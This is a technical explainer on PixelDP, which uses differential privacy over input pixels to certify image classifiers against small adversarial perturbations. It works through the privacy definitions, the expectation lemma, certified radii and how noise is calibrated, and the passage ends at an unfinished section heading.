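# Differential privacy over inputs as a certificate against adversarial examples

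## Adversarial examples, certificates and differential privacy

Differential privacy over inputs is a way to prove that no small change to an input can alter a machine-learning model's prediction. Differential privacy comes from the statistics of personal data, where it limits how much any one person's record can affect a published result. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) applied the same definition to a single image, treating its pixels as the records, and built a defence called PixelDP on it. Randomized smoothing has since replaced PixelDP. It also relies on random noise but can guarantee that predictions withstand larger input changes, and later work has derived this guarantee from privacy theory too.

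### Small changes to an image

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to change a model's prediction. A classic example is a small sticker on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car mistake it for a yield sign. If a classifier f assigns a label f(x) to an input x and the attacker adds a perturbation v, the attack succeeds when f(x + v) differs from f(x).

"Slightly" needs a measure, and the usual measures are norms of v. The 0-norm counts the entries that change (mathematicians would not call it a norm, but the name has stuck). The 1-norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. The 2-norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ∞-norm is the largest single change. Take a grey image of four pixels, each a number from 0 for black to 1 for white, and alter it in two ways:

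| Change to the four pixels | 0-norm | 1-norm | 2-norm | ∞-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (+0.1, +0.1, +0.1, +0.1) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In the top row, a few pixels change a lot, as they would if someone added a sticker. In the bottom row, every pixel changes a little, as it would under different lighting. The lighting change is larger in the 0-norm but smaller in every other norm.

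The norms differ much more for images of realistic size. Lecuyer and colleagues tested PixelDP on the Inception network, which takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers. Changing every number by 0.001, which nobody would see, produces a change with an ∞-norm of 0.001, a 2-norm of about 0.52 and a 1-norm of about 268. Moving a single colour value halfway across its range produces nearly the same 2-norm. A claim such as "robust up to 0.5" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the norm.

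A norm is also a crude measure of how different two images look to people. A photograph rotated by two degrees looks the same, but its pixel values change a great deal. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats the norm bound as a limit on what the attacker may do, not as a theory of perceptual similarity. This seems the right way to read every guarantee of this kind.

### Surviving attacks and having a proof

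A model f is robust at x to attacks of size L if f(x + v) = f(x) for every v whose norm is at most L. We can have two quite different reasons to believe that a model has this property.

One reason to believe a defence works is that people have attacked it and failed, but this kind of evidence has a poor record. Lecuyer and colleagues recount two cases. One group proposed distillation (training a network on another network's outputs) as a defence, and Carlini and Wagner broke it. Others argued that adversarial examples would fail in the real world because a moving camera slightly rotates and scales the image, until a new attack coped with both. An attack is a search for adversarial examples, so it may fail because there are none to find, because the search is too weak, or because the defence has merely made the gradients useless to it.

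Accuracy under attack is an average, even when it is measured honestly. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, point out that 90% accuracy doesn't show how easily an attack succeeds on the most fragile inputs. They planted deliberately mislabelled examples in the training data of a network that learns from attacked images. Small perturbations then restored the original label on 91.10% of the planted examples that the network had learned, while an ordinary attack of the same size succeeded on 36.82% of inputs. The gap shows how much an average can hide, although the two rates are not directly comparable, because the planted examples were chosen near the decision boundary and pushing a mislabelled image back to its true class should be easier than causing an error.

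The other ground is a certificate, a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the prediction, whatever method the attacker uses. Jung and Szyller observe that a single counterexample within the stated distance refutes a certificate but not a score of 90%, which already allows for some failures.

The certified radius is the distance around an input within which the prediction provably does not change. It is a lower bound, so the nearest input with a different prediction may be much farther away. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) lists three main ways to obtain such a bound: formal verification with solvers, networks designed to limit how fast their outputs change as the input changes, and randomized smoothing with its variants.

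A certificate guarantees that a model's prediction stays constant around an input, but that prediction may still be wrong. Certified accuracy is therefore the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least a chosen value T. At T = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy, and it cannot increase as T rises.

Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly. A strong attack of size 0.5 overturns 25 of the 90, and the certificate guarantees robustness at that size for 50 of the 90. The model is then both correct and robust at size 0.5 on between 50 and 65 images. Accuracy under a given attack can never be lower than certified accuracy, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, because an image that the attack overturns cannot have a valid certificate. The gap between the two can come from a weak attack, a loose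 proof or both, and the numbers alone don't show how much each contributes.

### Differential privacy

Suppose a hospital holds 1,000 patient records and publishes that 412 of the patients have diabetes. A week later, one patient withdraws her record and the hospital publishes an updated count of 411. Anyone who knows who withdrew can infer that she has diabetes, even though the hospital published only totals.

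Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the standard remedy in 2006. The hospital adds enough random noise to its answer to hide the effect of any one record. The US standards institute NIST lists the Census Bureau and large technology companies as users.

The definition needs two ingredients. Two databases x and x′ are neighbours if they differ in one record. A mechanism M is a randomized computation, so that M(x) is a draw from a probability distribution that depends on x. The mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

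Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

Since x and x′ can trade places, the inequality binds in both directions. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, no event becomes more than about 1.11 times as likely when one record changes; with ε = 1 the factor is 2.72. (Papers on robustness often write ε for the size of an attack. That is a different quantity.)

The term δ allows for events whose probabilities differ by more than the factor e^ε. For a database, δ has to be tiny. A mechanism that publishes each record in full with probability 0.05 satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 0.05, but on the hospital's data it would expose about fifty patients.

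A differentially private computation must be randomized unless it gives the same answer on every database. If a deterministic computation gives different answers on two databases, then changing one into the other a record at a time must pass through two neighbours with different answers. One of those answers has probability 1 on one neighbour and 0 on the other. Differential privacy requires the first probability to be at most a finite multiple of the second, which is impossible when the second is 0.

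How much noise is enough depends on the sensitivity Δ of the quantity in question: the most that it can change per unit of change in the input. For functions g of vectors the general form is

Δ_{p,q} = max over x ≠ x′ of ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖_q / ‖x − x′‖_p,

where p names the norm on inputs and q the norm on outputs. A count of patients has sensitivity 1, because one record can move it by at most 1.

The Laplace mechanism adds noise with density proportional to exp(−|z|/b) and scale b = Δ/ε, where Δ is measured in the 1-norm on outputs. At any output z, the densities for neighbours x and x′ have the ratio exp((|z − g(x′)| − |z − g(x)|)/b), which by the triangle inequality is at most exp(Δ/b) = e^ε. The mechanism therefore gives pure differential privacy, with δ = 0.

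For the hospital with ε = 0.5, the scale is b = 2. The published figure is then off by 2 on average and by more than 6 about one time in twenty, which is small for a count of 412. The probability that the published figure is 413 or more is ½e^(−1/2), or 0.303, if the true count is 412, and ½e^(−1), or 0.184, if the true count is 411. The ratio is e^0.5, or about 1.65, so an observer who sees such a figure can raise the odds that the missing patient was counted by only that factor.

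The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise to each output and measures sensitivity in the 2-norm. Its classical calibration is

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

which Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, state for ε and δ between 0 and 1. Here δ cannot be zero. The logarithm of the ratio of two shifted normal densities grows in a straight line with the output, so far out in the tail any factor e^ε eventually fails, and δ has to absorb the probability of landing there.

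For a single number, Gaussian noise has to be larger than Laplace noise. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the hospital's count needs Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 9.7, against 2.8 for Laplace noise. Gaussian noise has the advantage when there are many outputs. Suppose the hospital publishes 100 counts, and one patient could change each of them by 1. The sensitivity is 100 in the 1-norm but only √100 = 10 in the 2-norm, so each count needs Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 283 or Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 97. An image has thousands of coordinates, which is one reason Gaussian noise matters so much later on.

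The classical formula is also wasteful. Balle and Wang proved that Gaussian noise gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy, for any ε ≥ 0, if and only if

Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Solving this numerically for the single count brings the 9.7 down to about 7.0.

Much of what follows relies on two further properties. The first, post-processing, means that any further computation on a private output keeps the guarantee, provided it does not use the original input again. The hospital can round its noisy count or use it in a budget forecast, and the result satisfies the same inequality with the same ε and δ. This is because any event about the result is also an event about the noisy count, and the definition already covers every such event.

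Group privacy extends the guarantee to larger changes, but it weakens gradually as more records change. If two databases differ in k records, a chain of k steps between neighbours connects them, and applying the inequality at each step gives a factor of e^(kε). The allowance δ grows faster, to at most k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ. For ten records with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the factor is about 148 and the allowance about 0.009.

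### From a database to an image

Lecuyer and colleagues keep this definition and change what it refers to. The database becomes one test input.

| Private statistics | Image classifier |
|---|---|
| A database | One test image |
| A record | A pixel, or another input feature |
| Neighbours differ in one record | Neighbours lie within distance L in a chosen norm |
| The noisy statistic | Randomized class scores |
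| Several records change | The attacker makes a larger change |
| Work on the released figure | The layers of the network after the noise |

Written out, the requirement is that for every perturbation v with ‖v‖_p ≤ L and every set S of outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x + v) ∈ S] + δ.

With the 0-norm, the definition carries over almost unchanged, because counting altered pixels is the same operation as counting altered records. The 1-, 2- and ∞-norms need a more general notion of closeness. *Broadening the Scope of Differential Privacy Using Metrics* (Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues, 2013) had already provided one by letting the permitted factor be e^d(x, x′) for any distance metric d between inputs. Ordinary differential privacy is the case where d is ε times the number of differing records. The inputs need not be databases. One of the paper's examples is a person's location,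 where it may be harmless to reveal that someone is in Paris rather than New York but harmful to reveal where in Paris.

Chatzikokolakis and colleagues worked with the pure form, without δ, and credited earlier work on programming languages with the same generalization. The generalization also works with δ. Balle and Wang state the (ε, δ) definition for any symmetric neighbouring relation, and the proofs for Laplace and Gaussian noise depend only on how much the output can differ between neighbours before noise is added. Zhao writes a version in which ε grows in proportion to the distance while δ stays fixed, but a mechanism that is (ε, δ)-private at distance 1 does not necessarily satisfy this version at larger distances.

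In the hospital example, the adversary sees the output and tries to infer the input, whereas an adversary who crafts an adversarial example chooses the input and tries to change the output. The same inequality limits both attacks, because when a small change to the input barely affects the output distribution, the output reveals little about the change and the change does little to the output. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument in the other direction, using a robustness certificate to hide details of a user's input.

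This defense doesn't need to keep the pixels of a test image secret, so it can use privacy parameters that would be too weak for medical records. In *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply PixelDP to a newer type of network and calibrate most of their noise to ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. A large δ doesn't compromise anyone's privacy in their setting, but it does make the certificate harder to obtain. Protecting the privacy of training records is a separate goal, which Lecuyer and colleagues call orthogonal to theirs.

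An ordinary classifier is deterministic, so it can satisfy the inequality only if its prediction never changes between neighbours, which is what the certificate has to establish. PixelDP therefore makes the scores random and predicts from their averages. The inequality bounds how much these averages can change when the input changes slightly.

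## How a privacy guarantee certifies a prediction

Differential privacy limits the probabilities of events, such as the event that the score for "stop sign" exceeds 0.7. PixelDP predicts from average scores, so its certificate needs a limit on averages. Lecuyer and colleagues use a short lemma to derive this limit from the one on probabilities, and the rest of the certificate follows by algebra. They call the lemma "rather obvious" but knew of no earlier statement of it.

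### From probabilities to averages

Let A(x) be a random score between 0 and 1 that satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy for all pairs of inputs within distance L of each other. The lemma states that for every perturbation v of size at most L,

E[A(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[A(x + v)] + δ,

where E denotes the average over the noise.

The proof computes the average score from the probability that the score exceeds each threshold between 0 and 1. When these probabilities are plotted against the threshold, the area under the curve is the average score. For example, if a score is 0.9 in half of all runs and 0.3 in the other half, it exceeds every threshold below 0.3 with probability 1, and every threshold from there up to 0.9 with probability ½. The area is 0.3 + ½ · 0.6 = 0.6, which equals the average of 0.9 and 0.3. Zhao, who proves the lemma in the same way, calls this equality between the area and the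 average the layer-cake identity.

"The score exceeds t" is an event about the output, so the privacy inequality holds at every threshold, and we can integrate it:

E[A(x)] = ∫₀¹ Pr[A(x) > t] dt
≤ ∫₀¹ (e^ε · Pr[A(x + v) > t] + δ) dt
= e^ε · E[A(x + v)] + δ.

The last term is δ because the thresholds span an interval of length 1. The same steps would give 100δ for a score that could reach 100.

Since x and x + v are neighbours of each other, they can trade places in the lemma. This gives a ceiling and a floor for the average score after an attack:

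E[A(x + v)] ≤ e^ε · E[A(x)] + δ,
E[A(x + v)] ≥ e^(−ε) · (E[A(x)] − δ).

Both bounds depend only on the average score at the original input, so the method does not have to search through the possible perturbations. This makes it practical for large networks.

### The robustness condition

A classifier outputs one score per class. If the whole list of scores is differentially private, each score is too, by post-processing, so the two bounds apply to every class separately.

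Suppose the average scores for an image are 0.8 for class A and 0.2 for class B, the runner-up, and the scores are private with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. After any permitted attack, the score for A is at least (0.8 − 0.05)/1.649 = 0.455, and the score for B is at most 1.649 · 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.380, so the prediction is still A.

In general, class k keeps its lead if its floor lies above the ceiling of every other class i:

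e^(−ε) · (E[A_k(x)] − δ) > e^ε · max E[A_i(x)] + δ.

Multiplying by e^ε and moving δ to the right gives the PixelDP robustness condition:

E[A_k(x)] > e^(2ε) · max E[A_i(x)] + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

The factor e^ε appears twice because the top score may shrink by that factor while a rival's score grows by the same factor. In the example, the right-hand side is 2.718 · 0.2 + 2.649 · 0.05 = 0.676, which is below 0.8.

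The condition is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. With ε = 0.7 and δ = 0, the right-hand side for the same image is 0.811, so the condition fails, but an adversarial example may or may not exist.

The lemma applies to any score between 0 and 1, so one can choose which score to average. A network normally outputs a graded score for each class, such as 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. One can instead give the winning class a 1 and the others a 0 in each run. The average score of a class is then the probability that it wins under noise, and the averages for the most likely class and the runner-up are p_A and p_B. The lemma is hardly needed for these scores, since "class A wins" is already an event and the privacy guarantee applies to events directly.

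Winner-takes-all scores often separate the classes better. Suppose A beats B by 0.7 to 0.3 in 90% of runs and loses by the same margin in the rest. The graded scores average 0.66 and 0.34, whereas the winner-takes-all scores average 0.9 and 0.1. Lecuyer and colleagues found that winner-takes-all scores raised certified accuracy, partly because of this wider gap and partly because they allow tighter error bounds when the averages are estimates. They also made the model slightly less accurate under actual attacks.

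### Why the classifier predicts from an average

Running the network once with fresh noise and returning the top-scoring label would take less computation. In the running example, with p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.2, that classifier would return B in one run out of five on the original image, even without an attack. Privacy limits how much an attacker can raise this probability but doesn't reduce it to zero.

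Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who submits the same input until the classifier gets it wrong, which takes no skill. If each answer is independently right with probability p, then N answers are all right with probability p^N. For p = 0.8 and N = 10, this is 0.107, so the attacker gets at least one wrong answer about 89% of the time.

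Averaging a moderate number of runs reduces the problem but does not remove it. Lucas and colleagues tested classifiers that take a majority vote over noisy copies of an image. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. With fresh noise for every vote, accuracy against the persistent attacker fell as the number of attempts grew, even with 100 copies per vote. When they reused the same noise for every vote, repeating an attempt did not help the attacker.

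Reusing the noise makes the answers repeatable but does not certify them. A classifier that always adds the same noise pattern is the original network applied to a shifted image, and it can be as fragile as the original. The certificate applies to the exact average over all possible noise. This average is fixed for each input, so an attacker cannot succeed by repeating a query until the noise is favorable, and the lemma limits how fast the average can change as the input changes. Lucas and colleagues likewise attribute the robustness of such classifiers in their attack experiments to combining many nearby predictions rather than to unpredictability.

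Readers familiar with private statistics may worry about the averaging. If a hospital published 300 versions of a count, each with separately drawn noise, it would reveal far more than a single version would, because a reader could average the noise away. Privacy theory accounts for this loss with composition, the rule that gives the total guarantee when several private mechanisms run on the same input. Do PixelDP's repeated runs weaken its guarantee in the same way?

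Averaging the model's output over many runs does not weaken the guarantee, because the average itself need not be private. Robustness requires only that the average changes little when the input changes little, and the privacy of a single run is enough to prove that. As Lecuyer and colleagues explain, the repeated runs only estimate a fixed quantity, so more runs improve the estimate without changing ε or δ.

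### What δ costs

In private statistics, people often read δ as the probability that the guarantee fails, as it did for the fifty exposed hospital patients. If δ meant that here, a certificate with δ = 0.05 would offer little protection, since an attacker might hope to hit the 5% of cases where it fails.

An average of bounded scores cannot fail in this way. For example, a network might behave identically on x and x + v in 95% of runs and, in the other 5%, give class A a score of 1 on x and 0 on x + v. Even this drop, the largest possible in those runs, lowers the average by only 0.05. The lemma's bound accounts for this loss, and the robustness condition includes it for both classes in the term (1 + e^ε) · δ. The certificate therefore holds with certainty for exact averages, even when δ is positive. It is probabilistic in practice only because a real system has to estimate the averages from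 a limited number of runs.

So a larger δ increases the margin between the classes needed for a certificate. As ε approaches 0, the condition becomes p_A > p_B + 2δ. With δ = 0.05, an image whose top two classes are less than 0.10 apart gets no certificate, however small the attack.

With the same noise, a smaller δ means a larger ε, so making δ tiny is not a solution either. Yan and colleagues measured this trade-off on a CIFAR-10 model, using a form of Laplace noise whose guarantee includes a δ. They lowered the δ in the proof from 0.05 to 0.01 and kept the model and the noise the same. The share of images that the model classified correctly and that passed the test rose from 77.12% to 78.26% at radius 0, but fell from 51.65% to 47.80% at radius 0.05. In this setting δ is a tuning parameter, and the best value is the one that gives the largest proven radius.

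### The largest radius for a given noise level

So far we have fixed the attack size L in advance. In a working classifier, the noise is fixed instead, and we want to know how large an attack each prediction can withstand. The same noise gives a stronger guarantee against small attacks than against large ones, so we can raise L until the robustness condition fails. The largest L that satisfies the condition is the prediction's certified radius.

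Laplace noise makes this easy. Suppose the noise goes directly onto the pixels, so that the sensitivity Δ is 1. Noise of scale b then gives ε = L/b and δ = 0 against attacks of size L in the 1-norm. The condition reduces to p_A > e^(2L/b) · p_B, and solving for L gives

L < (b/2) · ln(p_A/p_B).

For p_A = 0.8, p_B = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the radius is 0.25 · ln 4 ≈ 0.347. The right-hand side of the condition is 0.779 at L = 0.34, so the image passes, and 0.844 at L = 0.36, so it fails. An attacker could therefore change one colour value by a third of its range, or spread the same total change over many pixels, without altering the prediction.

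The radius depends on the image as well as the noise, so it can be smaller or larger than the attack size used to set the noise. Suppose a designer chose b = 0.5 to obtain ε = 1 against attacks of size 0.5. The running example has a radius below 0.5, while an image with p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05 has a radius of 0.74.

(A warning for anyone who recomputes these figures from the original paper: Lecuyer and colleagues write σ for the standard deviation of Laplace noise in one formula and for its scale in another. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, so confusing them changes the radius by about 40%.)

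With Gaussian noise there is one more choice to make, because many pairs of ε and δ describe the same noise. First pick an ε. The largest δ that the condition can tolerate is

δ = (p_A − e^(2ε) · p_B) / (1 + e^ε).

The classical calibration of Gaussian noise, solved for the attack size with Δ = 1, then gives the radius in the 2-norm:

L = σ · ε / √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

For σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.6, the tolerable δ is (0.8 − 0.2 · 3.320)/(1 + 1.822) = 0.048, since e^1.2 = 3.320 and e^0.6 = 1.822. Then √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) = 2.552, and the radius is 0.25 · 0.6/2.552 = 0.059. The prediction is certified for every attack strictly smaller than this radius, because at the radius the floor for A and the ceiling for B meet at 0.413.

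Other choices of ε give other radii for the same image and the same noise:

| ε | Largest tolerable δ | Radius in the 2-norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.226 | 0.027 |
| 0.40 | 0.142 | 0.048 |
| 0.60 | 0.048 | 0.059 |
| 0.65 | 0.023 | 0.057 |
| 0.69 | 0.0017 | 0.047 |

A small ε gives a smaller radius than necessary because it guarantees more stability than the image needs. As ε approaches ½ ln(p_A/p_B) = 0.693, the factor e^(2ε) uses up the whole margin, leaving nothing for δ, and the radius shrinks to zero. The best ε is very close to 0.6. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) combines the two steps into one formula and maximizes it over ε, using these same probabilities in one example.

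The certificate remains valid even if the search for the best ε is imperfect. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2023) point out in *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* that every admissible ε gives a valid radius, so a poor search only yields a smaller one.

The classical Gaussian formula also requires ε ≤ 1, which caps the certified radius however confident the prediction is. Even if every run predicted class A, so that p_A = 1 and p_B = 0, the largest radius would be about 0.57σ, or 0.143 at σ = 0.25. The Laplace radius has no such cap and grows as p_B approaches zero. The cap comes from the calibration formula, not from Gaussian noise itself. Cullen and colleagues kept the robustness condition but replaced the classical formula with Balle and Wang's exact one, and obtained larger radii from the same probabilities.

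The Laplace radius of 0.35 and the Gaussian radius of 0.059 can't be compared directly, because they come from different amounts of noise and use different norms. The Laplace noise in the example has a standard deviation of 0.71, against 0.25 for the Gaussian, and a real network would be unlikely to keep the same p_A under both. A change's 2-norm never exceeds its 1-norm, so the Gaussian certificate also covers all changes up to 0.059 in the 1-norm. But a change to n numbers can have a 1-norm as large as √n times its 2-norm, so for an Inception image with 268,203 numbers, the Laplace radius of 0.35 guarantees only about 0.0007 in the 2-norm.

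### Scores that can be negative

A classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, but a regression model, which predicts a quantity such as a temperature, may produce negative numbers. An early version of the PixelDP paper wrongly stated the lemma for negative outputs too, and Lecuyer and colleagues later corrected it. The error did not affect their classification results.

The lemma's bound can fail when outputs are negative. A model that always outputs −1 is perfectly private, since its output doesn't depend on the input. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, the lemma would require −1 ≤ 1.649 · (−1), which is false. Multiplying a negative number by e^ε makes it smaller, so the upper bound drops below the value it should bound.

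The corrected lemma splits the output into a positive part A₊ = max(0, A) and a negative part A₋ = −min(0, A), so that A = A₊ − A₋. Neither part is ever negative, and the original lemma applies to each. The highest possible average after an attack combines the ceiling for A₊ with the floor for A₋, and the lowest combines the floor for A₊ with the ceiling for A₋. For outputs between a and c, with a ≤ 0 ≤ c, this gives

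E[A(x + v)] ≤ e^ε · E[A₊(x)] − e^(−ε) · E[A₋(x)] + cδ − e^(−ε) · aδ,
E[A(x + v)] ≥ e^(−ε) · E[A₊(x)] − e^ε · E[A₋(x)] − e^(−ε) · cδ + aδ.

Suppose a model predicts temperatures between −20 and 40 °C, and for some input the positive part of its output averages 6 °C and the negative part 1 °C, so the mean prediction is 5 °C. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, no permitted attack can move the mean below 4.27 or above 5.78 °C. A regression certificate is an interval around the prediction, and the user must decide whether it is narrow enough.

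The width of this interval depends on where the scale places zero. In kelvins the same prediction is about 278, every output is positive, and a factor of e^0.1 alone permits a rise of 29 degrees. Measuring predictions from a typical value can narrow the interval, and it does not weaken the privacy guarantee because subtracting a constant from the output is post-processing.

The range of the outputs also matters, because δ now multiplies a and c. If the outputs are unbounded, these terms are infinite, so Lecuyer and colleagues require δ = 0, which Laplace noise provides. With Gaussian noise, one can clip the outputs to a wide range and choose a δ small enough to compensate.

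## Where the noise is added and how much is needed

The examples so far put the noise directly on the pixels. PixelDP can also add it inside the network, and Lecuyer and colleagues did so in their own experiments. They split the network into two parts. The first part, g, turns the image into a list of intermediate numbers, called features, and the second part, h, computes the class scores from the noisy features:

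A(x) = h(g(x) + Z).

Here Z is a vector of independent random numbers, redrawn in every run, and the noise layer is the step that adds it. If g(x) + Z is differentially private, then A(x) is too, by post-processing, however complicated h is.

The argument fails if h also receives x directly. If a connection carried the clean image past the noise, h could ignore the noisy features and classify the clean image, and the result would be as fragile as an ordinary network. Many image networks contain skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. No skip connection may start before the noise and end after it. ResNets, a common type of network built from blocks with skip connections, still work because each connection can lie entirely on one side of the noise layer.

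### Calibrating the noise

An attack of size L can move the features by at most ΔL, where Δ is the sensitivity of g. The noise has to hide a shift of that size, so the standard formulas for Laplace and Gaussian noise apply with ΔL in place of Δ:

Laplace noise has scale b = Δ_{p,1} · L / ε, with δ = 0. Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ = Δ_{p,2} · L · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, for ε ≤ 1.

As before, the subscripts name the norms on the input and on the output, which here consists of the features.

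With L = 0.1, ε = 1, δ = 0.05 and a sensitivity of 1, 1.25/δ = 25 and √(2 ln 25) = 2.537, so σ is about 0.254. On pixels with values from 0 to 1, this noise is visible as strong grain. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the noise has a typical 2-norm of 0.254 · √3072, or about 14, compared with 0.1 for the attack. The network can tolerate this much noise because random noise, unlike a perturbation chosen by an attacker, rarely points in a harmful direction.

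The required σ is proportional to L. It is 0.76 for L = 0.3 and 2.54 for L = 1, and accuracy falls as σ grows. With Balle and Wang's exact condition, a σ of about 0.13 is enough for L = 0.1.

If the noise stays fixed, doubling the size of the attack doubles ε. δ does not change, provided ε stays at or below 1 for Gaussian noise, because the larger attack enters the formula as a single larger shift. Under the general rule for group privacy, δ would change too.

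### Noise on the pixels

When noise is added to the pixels, g leaves the image unchanged. Its sensitivity is exactly 1 if the attack and the noise mechanism use the same norm, so it doesn't need to be estimated. Every layer of the network belongs to h and can take any form. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states that, for Gaussian noise, the resulting bounds hold regardless of the model's architecture. The drawback is the extra computation, because every new draw of noise has to pass through the whole network.

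### Noise after the first layer

Many networks start with a linear layer, which multiplies the image by a matrix W of learned weights. A change v in the image changes the output by Wv, so the sensitivity is the largest factor by which W can stretch a change. For example, if the image has two pixels and W has the rows (0.3, 0) and (0.4, 0.5), raising the first pixel by 1 changes the output by the first column, (0.3, 0.4), and raising the second by 1 changes it by the second column, (0, 0.5).

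An attacker with a 1-norm budget of 1 can change the output only by a weighted sum of these columns, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. No such sum is longer than the longest column, so the sensitivity is the largest column norm. With a 2-norm budget of 1, the attacker can raise both pixels by 0.71. The output then moves by (0.21, 0.64), which has length 0.67, although each column has length only 0.5. This length is the largest singular value of W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector in the 2-norm.

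For L = 0.1, ε = 1 and, with Gaussian noise, δ = 0.05, the example needs the following noise:

| Attack norm | Noise | Sensitivity of the layer | Value here | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | Laplace | Largest 1-norm of a column | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 1-norm | Gaussian | Largest 2-norm of a column | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 2-norm | Gaussian | Largest singular value | 0.67 | 0.17 |

Tight bounds for the ∞-norm are computationally hard to find, so Lecuyer and colleagues use looser ones, such as √n times the largest singular value for an image of n numbers. They acknowledge that the results are worse.

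In image networks the first layer is usually a convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position. A convolution is also linear, but its matrix is very large. *Fantastic Four* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) gives a size of 802,816 by 150,528 for a typical first layer. The column norms are still easy to compute, because the only nonzero entries in a column are the filter weights that multiply one input value.

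The largest singular value is harder to compute, and a popular shortcut can be badly wrong. The shortcut rearranges the filter weights into a small matrix and computes that matrix's largest singular value. For the first layer of a ResNet-18 network trained on ImageNet, Singla and Feizi found that the shortcut gives about 4.1, while the true value is 15.9. Calibrating with the shortcut would therefore add only about a quarter of the noise needed, and the certificate would be invalid.

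Singla and Feizi proved that multiplying the shortcut's value by √(hw), for a filter of h by w pixels, gives an upper bound. Here the factor is 7 and the bound is 28.9. They take the smallest of this bound and three similar ones, which is 2% to 55% above the true value in the network's other layers. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) gives a newer bound that holds for any treatment of the image's edges and is at most √(hw) times the true value.

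Exact singular values can also be computed for convolutions that wrap around at the edges. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2018) uses Fourier transforms to split the huge matrix into many small ones. In a test that limited the singular values after every training step, 10,000 steps took 11,004 seconds with this method and 14,490 with the shortcut. A certificate needs this calculation only once, after training, so there is little reason to rely on a heuristic.

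Preprocessing can also affect the sensitivity. The ResNet that Lecuyer and colleagues started from first standardizes each image by subtracting the mean of its pixels and dividing by their standard deviation. If the pixels of a nearly uniform image have a standard deviation of 0.01, this step magnifies small changes about a hundredfold. It would have been harmless after the noise, but before the noise it makes the sensitivity depend on the input, so Lecuyer and colleagues removed it. Removing it also made the undefended network more accurate.

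### Noise deeper in the network

When several layers precede the noise, the product of their sensitivities is an upper bound on their combined sensitivity. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has sensitivity 1 and so leaves the product unchanged. Other layers can make the product grow exponentially with depth, as Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) point out in *Parseval Networks*. Skip connections before the noise also increase the bound, since a block that outputs x + f(x) can have a sensitivity of 1 plus that of f.

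The product of the layers' sensitivities is often far larger than the network's true sensitivity, because multiplying them assumes that every layer stretches the same change as much as it can. Suppose one layer doubles the first feature and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has sensitivity 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, which means their true sensitivity is 1. Ten such layers would have a product of 1,024 and a true sensitivity of 1. Noise based on the product would give a valid certificate, but it would be about a thousand times larger than needed and would obscure the image.

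Lecuyer and colleagues also considered batch normalization unsuited to such bounds. This common layer shifts and rescales each feature, using means and variances from a batch of training images. This view seems too strong for a trained network, because the means and variances are constant at prediction time, which makes the layer a fixed linear map. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) gives the layer's sensitivity as the largest |γ|/√Var over all features, where γ is a learned scale and Var is the stored variance. A feature with γ = 1 and a variance of 0.01 has a sensitivity of 10.

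Keeping the sensitivity small during training is the harder problem. In the experiments in *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022), forcing the sensitivity of batch normalization down to 1 tended to make models diverge or fail to train. The paper instead uses a learned cap on each layer's sensitivity, with a penalty on large caps.

Some newer layers have no finite bound. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that attention, the central operation of transformer networks, can amplify changes without limit when its inputs are unrestricted. Layer normalization, another standard part of transformers, has a gain that grows without limit as the variance of its input approaches zero. Substitutes with finite bounds exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified through such bounds at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.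 These layers need no bound if the noise is added before them, so a transformer can still serve as h.

### Noise in an autoencoder

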